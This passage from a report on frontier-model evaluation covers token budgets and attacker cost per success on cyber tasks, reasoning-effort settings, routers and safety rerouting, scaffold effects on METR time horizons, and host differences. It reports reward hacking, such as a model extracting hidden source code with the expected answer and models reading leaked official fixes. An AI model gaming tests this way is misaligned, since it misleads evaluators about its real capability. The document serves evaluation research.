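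The upper part of these curves is based on few runs. For three of the models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that. Results also depend on the checkpoint. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs. McFadyen and colleagues used the newer checkpoint and found that its curve had flattened before the cap.

Long runs can be cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, capture-the-flag runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The main expense for an evaluator is repeating such runs across many tasks.

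A low success rate can mislead if an attacker can keep trying. Like OpenAI, Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

If a model succeeds in 5% of runs and each run costs $10, one success costs $200 on average. An attacker who spends $200 on 20 runs still has a 36% chance of no success, and would need 59 runs, or $590, to be 95% sure of at least one. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* reports that a model broke through a simulated network in about 4% of runs. The average run cost $40, so a success cost $965 on average, which many criminals could afford.

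The cost per success also depends on the token limit. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 in the earlier example of five runs. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the runs cost $33 in total and three succeed, at $11 per success. With a limit of 3 million, they cost $14 and two succeed, at $7 per success. With a limit of 2 million, they cost $10 and only one succeeds, at $10 per success. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on difficult cyber tasks. As the limit rises, the cost per success first falls, then rises because failed runs go on for longer. The cheapest limit for an attacker may therefore be well below the limit that shows the most a model can do.

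Irregular notes that the measure suits attackers who can retry freely. It is less useful if a failed attempt alerts the defender or closes off the route. If no run succeeds, there is no cost per success to report, but the amount spent still matters. Readers learn much more from a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of attempts than from one the evaluator gave up on after $2.

### Reporting a curve that is still rising

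A score that is still rising at the cap is a lower bound, and evaluators should report how fast it was rising. In the example of five runs, they could report that the model solved the task in 60% of runs with 10 million tokens, up from 40% with 5 million. They should also state how many runs succeeded, how many the scaffold stopped and how many ran out of tokens, so that readers can tell whether a larger budget could have helped.

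A full curve is better still. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, argues that companies' preparedness frameworks, which set out how they handle dangerous capabilities, should also take account of realistic high-compute use. Full curves are expensive, so evaluators would like to predict them from shorter runs. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs of 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a model would solve, and safety evaluators often need to know whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing.

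AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. Until these are available, evaluators could compare their token cap with what a plausible attacker could afford. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million, while the success rate was still rising, could not conclude that the model was below the threshold.

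## Reasoning effort and automatic routing: GPT-5 and its successors

Another team can copy a token budget, but most people who use a model never set one. They choose a reasoning effort or accept the default, and in some products a router selects it for them. An evaluator who reports "high effort" is reporting the setting they requested, which may not match how much the model reasoned.

### What an effort setting fixes

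OpenAI's reasoning models accept effort levels from none to max, Google's Gemini models have a "thinking level", and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes a numeric effort setting. Wei et al. (2026) report in *Exstill* that raising DeepSeek's setting from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. The model used about 2.5 times as many output tokens, so the amount of reasoning did not increase in proportion to the setting.

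Similar labels can also refer to different mechanisms. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to respond to effort words in the system prompt. The developers of Kimi K3 penalized it during training for exceeding a token budget. With Qwen3, the software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a hard limit. Qwen3's method guarantees a maximum amount of reasoning, while the other two only make longer or shorter reasoning more likely.

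When a request doesn't specify an effort level, the model uses its default, which varies by model. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports, from documentation and test requests, that in July 2026 the default was medium on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and high on Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no effort setting. Anthropic also has a separate switch for thinking. By default, thinking was always on in Fable 5 and off in Opus 4.8, while Sonnet 5 set its own amount of thinking, so "Claude at default settings" described three different configurations across these three models.

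### Requested and measured reasoning

Moon gave Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of a 2026 mathematics contest, running each problem five times with high effort requested and five times with no effort level specified. According to Anthropic's documentation, these are the same configuration. Requests that specified high effort cost 8.0 cents on average and the others cost 7.0 cents, a statistically significant difference, but the number of correct answers was almost equal (139 and 137 out of 150). Moon always queued the request that specified high effort first, so the order rather than the setting may have caused the cost difference.

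In 9 of the 150 high-effort requests, the model used no reasoning tokens. On one problem, the cost of the same high-effort request ranged from less than a tenth of a cent, for a wrong answer, to 39 cents, for a correct one.

In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) defined low effort as a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, medium as 8,192 and high as 24,576, and allowed another 4,096 tokens for the answer. They tested 27 configurations on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. They found from the logs that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when they requested no reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that turned reasoning off.

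With the medium limit, models used only 7% to 20% of the available tokens, or roughly 570 to 1,640 per question. This probably explains why going from low to medium added just 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points. Turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Long agent tasks can use far larger budgets, but on short questions a high limit is a poor indicator of how much a model reasoned. Evaluators should report the average number of reasoning tokens used as well as the setting.

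### Whether the setting changes the ranking

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) tested 18 models in 42 configurations on 1,440 problems in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at its highest setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.3 points lower at high than at medium, a difference that could be chance. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of five models solved.

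| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.5 | 77.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 48.3 | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28.4 | 29.4 | 39.2 (xhigh) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.2 | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.6 | 34.5 | 33.2 |

The top two models rank the same at every effort level, but the order of the models below them depends on the level. Qwen3.8 27B beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 12 points at low and trails it by 5 at medium. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite change places twice, although their gaps at low and high are under 2 points and could easily be noise. Comparing models at different levels can hide even a large gap between them. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low scores slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro at high, but it scores almost 20 points higher when both run at high.

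### Effort in agents

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published a comparison of effort levels in eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They used two question-and-answer benchmarks and two agent benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and kept the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same at every level.

More effort usually raised the overall score, but not always. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 TerminalBench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, the next level up, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Each agent ran only once per task and level, so chance could easily explain that difference. When Sun and colleagues ran each task four times on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict. This is fair evidence that extra effort had stopped helping GPT-5.6 Sol, but weak evidence that it did harm. Sun and colleagues also cite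 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a separate project in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

Costs rose much more reliably with effort. On TerminalBench tasks that a model solved at every level, going from low to xhigh multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Sonnet 5. The largest increase for any model and benchmark was 42-fold. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller version, cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, because it averaged 21.5 steps per task instead of 5.4, and an agent rereads the growing conversation at each step.

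Effort also changed how the agents solved tasks. The software projects in SWE-Bench Pro came with their full edit history, which could include the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A gain from higher effort may come from finding leaked answers more often, so evaluators who raise the effort should read some transcripts.

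Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest if the attempt fails an outside check. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on TerminalBench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut costs by 17%. The comparison favors their method, however, because only their method allows a second attempt. Letting the models choose an effort level from the task description alone worked no more consistently than choosing at random. A router has the same difficulty because it must also choose before any model attempts the task.

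### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 as a group of models. In ChatGPT, a router sent each request either to gpt-5-main, which was fast, or to gpt-5-thinking, which reasoned before answering. It chose based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools needed and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limit got smaller "mini" versions. Developers who used the programming interface (API) called the thinking models directly, so "GPT-5" referred to the routed system in ChatGPT but to a thinking model in the API.

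OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that the company continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models. The product could therefore change while the weights of the models behind it stayed the same.

The system card reports separate scores for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, with further results for the smaller models in an appendix. It has no table of scores for the routed system, although OpenAI had testers try to break the finished product's safeguards. gpt-5-thinking did much better than gpt-5-main on some tests. It scored 46.2% on the hardest HealthBench questions, compared with 25.5% for gpt-5-main. In a test of known jailbreaks involving nonviolent crime, it gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for gpt-5-main. ChatGPT's performance on these tests depended on how often the router chose each model, which the card does not report.

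OpenAI focused its dangerous-capability tests on gpt-5-thinking, but gpt-5-thinking-mini did better at hacking simulated networks. Without help, the mini model solved one scenario in 2 of 30 runs, while gpt-5-thinking solved none. That difference alone could be luck, but with hints the mini model solved the same scenario consistently and was the first model to solve a harder one. OpenAI thought this was likely because gpt-5-thinking tended to stop sooner. Testing only gpt-5-thinking would have underestimated what the product could do, although OpenAI concluded that neither model reached its threshold for high cyber risk.

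Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the router, which he called the "autoswitcher", had been down for part of its first day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. He also announced changes to how the router chose between models and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. An evaluator who tested ChatGPT on August 7 and again two days later would have tested different systems under the same name.

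OpenAI soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). It later removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, making the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*). It also scheduled the original GPT-5 models for removal from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026). After these changes, nobody can measure the system that most people used at launch.

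OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5 has a router. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that outsiders cannot rule out that GPT-4 had one too.

### Rerouting as a safeguard

Some developers also reroute requests for safety reasons. OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex came with automated monitors for suspicious hacking activity. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the system sends flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and shows the user a notice. OpenAI also invites security researchers to apply for more capable or permissive models, so two people who send the same prompt may get answers from different models, depending on their accounts.

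Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a similar arrangement for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains to developers how to detect a blocked request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, users can turn off automatic switching, and the conversation then pauses instead. Some requests to the newer Opus 5 and 5.5 also go to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*).

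Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are separate releases that share an underlying model. In its announcement, Anthropic reported how often Mythos 5 misbehaved in an assessment and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar. That inference is reasonable. Fable 5 occasionally switches to Opus 4.8, but this should make little difference because Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had similar results. The same inference would fail for hacking ability, which the safeguards are meant to limit.

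Another Fable 5 safeguard, meant to limit the model's help with building advanced AI systems, was harder for evaluators to deal with. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and that users would not see the change. The methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. An outside team testing whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research might have got a low score without knowing why, and its logs would still have shown the correct model name. After complaints, Anthropic said it would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tell users each time, according to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

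### The score of a routed product

Suppose a router sends 70% of requests to a fast model that scores 40% on a benchmark, and 30% to a reasoning model that scores 80%. The product's score is then

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 28% + 24% = 52%

Neither model's own report would contain this figure. If the router breaks and sends everything to the fast model, the product falls to 40%.

The calculation is valid only if both models get equally hard questions, which a good router is designed to avoid. Suppose 70% of the questions are easy and 30% are hard. The fast model solves 55% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, which still averages 40%, and the reasoning model solves 80% of both. If the router sends exactly the hard questions to the reasoning model, the product scores 62.5%. If it sends the reasoning model the same share of questions but all of them are easy, the product scores 47.5%. Component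 scores and traffic shares are therefore not enough to work out the product's score, which has to be measured by running the benchmark through the router.

### Which model to test, and how to log it

If the claim is about the most harm a product could help someone do, the evaluator should test the strongest component at its highest available effort, because an attacker can choose the thinking mode or use the API and has no reason to accept an average of 52%. The GPT-5 hacking results show that evaluators may need to test every component to find which is strongest.

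To support claims about what ordinary users get, such as how often ChatGPT gives bad medical advice, evaluators should test the routed product with its default settings. To assess safeguards, they should test both the product and each component that users can reach, since an attacker may prefer a weaker model that refuses less. With GPT-5, that weaker model would have been gpt-5-main.

In either case, evaluators should log which model answered each request. Moon recorded the model requested and the model named in the response, and found that "gpt-5.4-mini" resolved to a version dated March 17, 2026. Evaluators should also log the reasoning effort they requested, or that they didn't set one, along with the reasoning tokens used, the account's access level, any fallback notice and the date. Apps may not reveal all of this, in which case the report should list what is unknown.

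The report can then give each model's score and the share of requests it answered. In agent evaluations, a fallback can happen partway through a run, leaving a second model to finish the first one's work. An evaluator measuring the product should include such runs in the score, but one measuring the stronger model's capability should exclude them and report how many there were, because the tasks that trigger a fallback are often the dangerous ones that the test is about.

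## Scaffolds: METR's time-horizon measurements

Evaluators usually choose the scaffold themselves, although they cannot control a company's router. METR estimates time horizons using a handful of scaffolds, mainly at a 50% success rate, whereas AISI uses 80%. The estimates depend on which scaffold METR picks and which runs it counts as successes, even though OpenAI cites METR's measurements as an example of a well-standardized comparison.

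### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The current version has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it uses estimates. The professionals start each task without prior context, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the project.

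Each model then makes several independent runs at every task. METR's methods page gives six runs per task, while METR (2026), in a March post on the statistics, gives eight as typical. Each run passes or fails, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, p is 50% whatever the value of β. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the curve predicts 80% success on a 30-minute task and 20% on an 8-hour one. If β is 0.5 instead, success falls more gradually, and the model reaches 80% only on tasks of 7.5 minutes or less.

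METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so that large families don't dominate. It gets confidence intervals by resampling families, tasks and runs.

The horizon also depends on tasks much shorter than the horizon. As an experiment, METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, it lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer flattened to fit a few failures on easy tasks. Using other reasonable curves reduces recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable, since it has few tasks that long.

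### What stays the same across models

METR keeps the tasks, human times, scoring method and curve the same for all the models it reports together, but it chooses a scaffold for each model separately. It first tries the model on a small development set of tasks, picks a scaffold and fixes any spurious failures. Then it tests the model on a separate, larger set.

METR usually uses either Triframe or ReAct, the simple loop that AISI also used. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals. It then carries out the top-rated action. METR measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct and 8 million tokens per run, and GPT-5 with Triframe and 16 million, so comparing their time horizons also means comparing two configurations. Preliminary results suggested that each model did better with the scaffold METR used for it.

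Some readers suspected that the AI companies' own coding tools would do better than ReAct or Triframe. METR (2026) tested this in February by running Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its result.

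One possible reason is that companies design these tools for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR's software for connecting the tools to its tests was also rough, and better software might have raised the tools' scores moderately.

### New tasks and new software

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. These changes raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. In the same release, METR moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

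METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the others because they were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR ran two older OpenAI models on the new tasks only in Vivaria, because OpenAI withdrew them before METR moved away from it.

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes (55%) and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320 minutes (11%), while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Progress looked faster because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. Since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones, although the two sets of estimates cover slightly different models.

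To separate the effects of the tasks and the software, METR ran some models in several combinations. The table gives their horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
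| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

For o3, the new software lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks, and the new tasks then raised it by about half. The software change shifted Sonnet 4.5's horizon more than o3's, but a task-by-task comparison found significant differences only for GPT-4o and o3. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and scaffold that came with Vivaria. On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference to the horizons of the three models tested. METR's conclusion that the tasks and chance explain most of the changes is well supported, and readers can check it because METR published the intermediate results.

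### The scoring rule: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, which evaluators call reward hacking. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them. OpenAI reports an initial estimate of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4's time horizon. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting runs that involved reward hacking as successes. Both estimates used the same model, tasks, scaffold and transcripts, and differed only in the scoring rule.

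The choice mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with ReAct. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published the estimate under three rules in June:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
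| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Discarding those runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, which would make the scoring problem partly a scaffold problem. Publishing all three figures was the right response, because a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" could not have known how much the estimate depended on the rule for scoring cheating runs.

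### When a shared scaffold understates a model

METR tested Claude Code and Codex and found that models gained little from using their developer's own tool, but other evaluators have found large differences between scaffolds. Results from a shared scaffold will understate a model's capability if the scaffold lacks a feature the model benefits from, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 with and without compaction showed.

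One large gap comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had run many models on it with one shared scaffold, CORE-Agent. In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the leaderboard's team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team confirmed the result, and Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reported these scores:

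| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, with CORE-Agent, but it scored 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. The team then found grading errors, and correcting them raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. Many of these errors had gone unnoticed because earlier agents rarely got far enough to trigger them.

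The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a single run for each of these entries, and one task is worth 2.2 points. Opus 4.1's loss in Claude Code is four tasks and could be chance, but Opus 4.5's gain is 16 tasks. Kapoor was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

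By contrast, *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) gives no sign that a shared scaffold held back either of the two leading models. The benchmark, from September 2026, has 53 tasks taken from real changes to SGLang, a program for running language models. Each model attempted every task three times in mini-SWE-agent, a shared scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and three times in its developer's own tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% in Codex. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code. These gaps are three and nine runs out of 159, so there is only weak evidence that Claude Code held Claude Opus 5 back.

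### The factorial study

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested scaffolds on safety benchmarks and found that they mattered little on average. It ran every combination of six models, four benchmarks and four set-ups. The set-ups were a direct prompt, ReAct, a multi-agent scaffold, and "map-reduce", which splits a question into parts and sends them to separate model calls. According to the author's own account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the choice of scaffold explained 0.4% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 19.3%.

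Two of the three scaffolds stayed within 2 points of the direct prompt on average. The third, map-reduce, lowered scores by 7.3 points overall and cut the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 83.5% to 64.2%. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, and map-reduce almost always dropped the answer options when it split a question up. The author traced most of the loss to this fault. A version that kept the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss.

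Answer format has a large effect even without a scaffold. On BBQ, a test of social bias, models gave safe answers 83.0% of the time to multiple-choice questions and 99.2% of the time when the same questions were open-ended. An evaluator should record the format and check that the scaffold preserves it. A scaffold that deletes the answer options has changed the score, and explaining how does not make the score more accurate.

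### Why the studies differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the statistic. A small share of the variance can go with a sizable difference in scores, because single pass-or-fail results vary so much. Suppose two scaffolds each account for half the runs, the overall success rate is 50%, and the gap between the scaffolds is d. The variance between scaffolds is (d/2)² and the total variance is 0.25, so the scaffold explains a share of

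(d/2)² / 0.25 = d²

A gap of 10 points explains only 1% of the variance, and a gap of about 6 points explains 0.4%. A 6-point gain is still large enough that many AI companies would advertise it.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) shows the same thing on coding tasks. Across three models and three scaffolds, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance. That small share doesn't mean scaffolds are unimportant, since the choice of model clearly matters and explained only 2.7%. The scaffold did affect token use, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

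An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. In the factorial study, map-reduce lowered the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted flattering the user from 49.0% to 32.2%, but raised it for Llama 4 from 11.0% to 29.8%, so the two changes nearly cancel out when averaged. Such effects are visible when someone looks at one model in one scaffold, which is how CORE-Bench became a striking case.

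The tasks differ too. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without a scaffold, so adding one mostly creates ways to fail. Long agent tasks need a scaffold, but METR and Williams et al. also used long tasks and found little advantage in the companies' tools. The quality of the shared scaffold more likely explains why their results differ from CORE-Bench's. METR adjusts its scaffolds on a development set, and mini-SWE-agent gives the model few instructions that could become outdated.

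Scores also depend on how the scaffold is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A gap that large reflects the adapter more than the model, and evaluators can find such faults only by reading failed runs. When METR read the failed runs from its test of Codex and Claude Code, it found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks.

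The evidence is mixed on whether the choice of scaffold affects stronger models less. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran models in seven scaffolds and found that stronger models' results varied less across scaffolds when the threshold for success was lenient (a correlation of −0.73). The pattern disappeared when only full credit counted (+0.16).

### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

A shared scaffold leaves fewer possible explanations for a difference between two models' results. It is also cheaper, and outsiders can apply it to a new model without the developer's help. In some tests it gives the same ranking as the alternatives. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Claude Code, in each developer's own tool and in the open-source OpenCode, and the models ranked in the same order in all three setups.

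*When Agents Fail* (2026), however, found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark, as happened with Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had assumed that models and scaffolds were independent enough that one scaffold would work for every model. After the CORE-Bench result, the team was considering several changes, including identifying scaffolds that suit particular models.

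To give each model its best scaffold, an evaluator would have to try several, because the developer's own tool is not always the best. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of three benchmarks, and that Codex was never the best for GPT. Each additional scaffold would require over 1,300 runs from METR if it used all 228 tasks and six runs per task. Reporting the highest of several test scores would also reward luck, as with private testing on Arena. METR avoids this by choosing the scaffold on separate tasks.

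A scaffold can also be tailored too closely to a test. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for the small model GPT-5.4-mini on four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. The strong models could practice on 5% of the questions. The best scaffold raised average accuracy from 49% to 91%, largely by moving the reasoning into ordinary code and enforcing the answer format. That score is weak evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini can do on a problem nobody has prepared it for, because it depends heavily on the model that built the scaffold.

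Evaluators can report scores from both the shared scaffold and one tailored to the model, much as the processor benchmark SPEC CPU has separate "base" and "peak" scores. Readers would use the shared-scaffold score for trends and comparisons, and the tailored score to judge whether a model could be dangerous. Williams and colleagues reported both scores for their top two models, and the small gaps suggest that the shared scaffold is adequate for those measurements. On CORE-Bench, readers who saw the 36-point gap for Opus 4.5 would have known not to rely on the shared score.

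Reporting both would double some costs, so it makes most sense for the few models at the frontier. The evaluator should also give each scaffold's version number, as *Beyond Final Scores* does (Claude Code 2.1.152, for example). Popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, according to a count cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, and these releases mostly change the prompts, the tools and how the scaffold manages the conversation.

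## Sampling and serving: one open-weight model on many hosts

After choosing a scaffold, an evaluator must decide whose servers will run the model. Many companies sell access to the popular open-weight models, usually using the same published weights. If the weights, tasks and requested settings are the same, any difference in scores must come from the serving stack or from chance.

### How far hosts differ

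In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on AIME, a US mathematics contest. It requested high reasoning effort and made 32 runs per host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores, which ranged from 93.3% on six hosts to 36.7% on CompactifAI. CompactifAI sells highly compressed versions of models, which probably explains its result. Microsoft Azure scored 80% because it ran an old version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. That version ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort.

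Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a more careful comparison a year later. It runs each model on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, uses the resulting accuracy as a reference, and reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of it. The tests cover tool calling, hard academic questions and long documents. In November 2026, 10 of the 15 hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored between 97% and 104% of the reference, according to Artificial Analysis's *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The table shows some of the hosts.

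| Host | AIME median, August 15, 2025 | After fixes, August 20, 2025 | Percentage of reference, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% | 78% |

The last column comes from different tests, so Together AI's 81% doesn't mean its service got worse. But Amazon Bedrock went from near the bottom of one comparison to the top of the other, so evaluators should not rely on an old list of good hosts.

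### Output limits, settings and precision

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a similar test of five open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Epoch concluded that faults at the host were the largest source of evaluation errors. gpt-oss's score ranged only from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions.

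Some hosts cut replies off below the output limit they advertised. Others had limits too low for the test, since gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 tokens to answer properly. Artificial Analysis found that another model, GLM-5.2, scored half the reference score or less on Humanity's Last Exam when run on the most restrictive hosts. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect directly with a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems. The model scored 52% with a 256-token limit, which cut off 59% of its replies, and 93% with a 1,024-token limit, which let almost every reply finish.

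Hosts can also fail to pass a setting to the model. When Epoch reached Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, the effort level was not passed on correctly and gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Other hosts rejected requests because of rate limits. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then scored them as wrong, which was reasonable for comparing hosts but would understate the model's ability.

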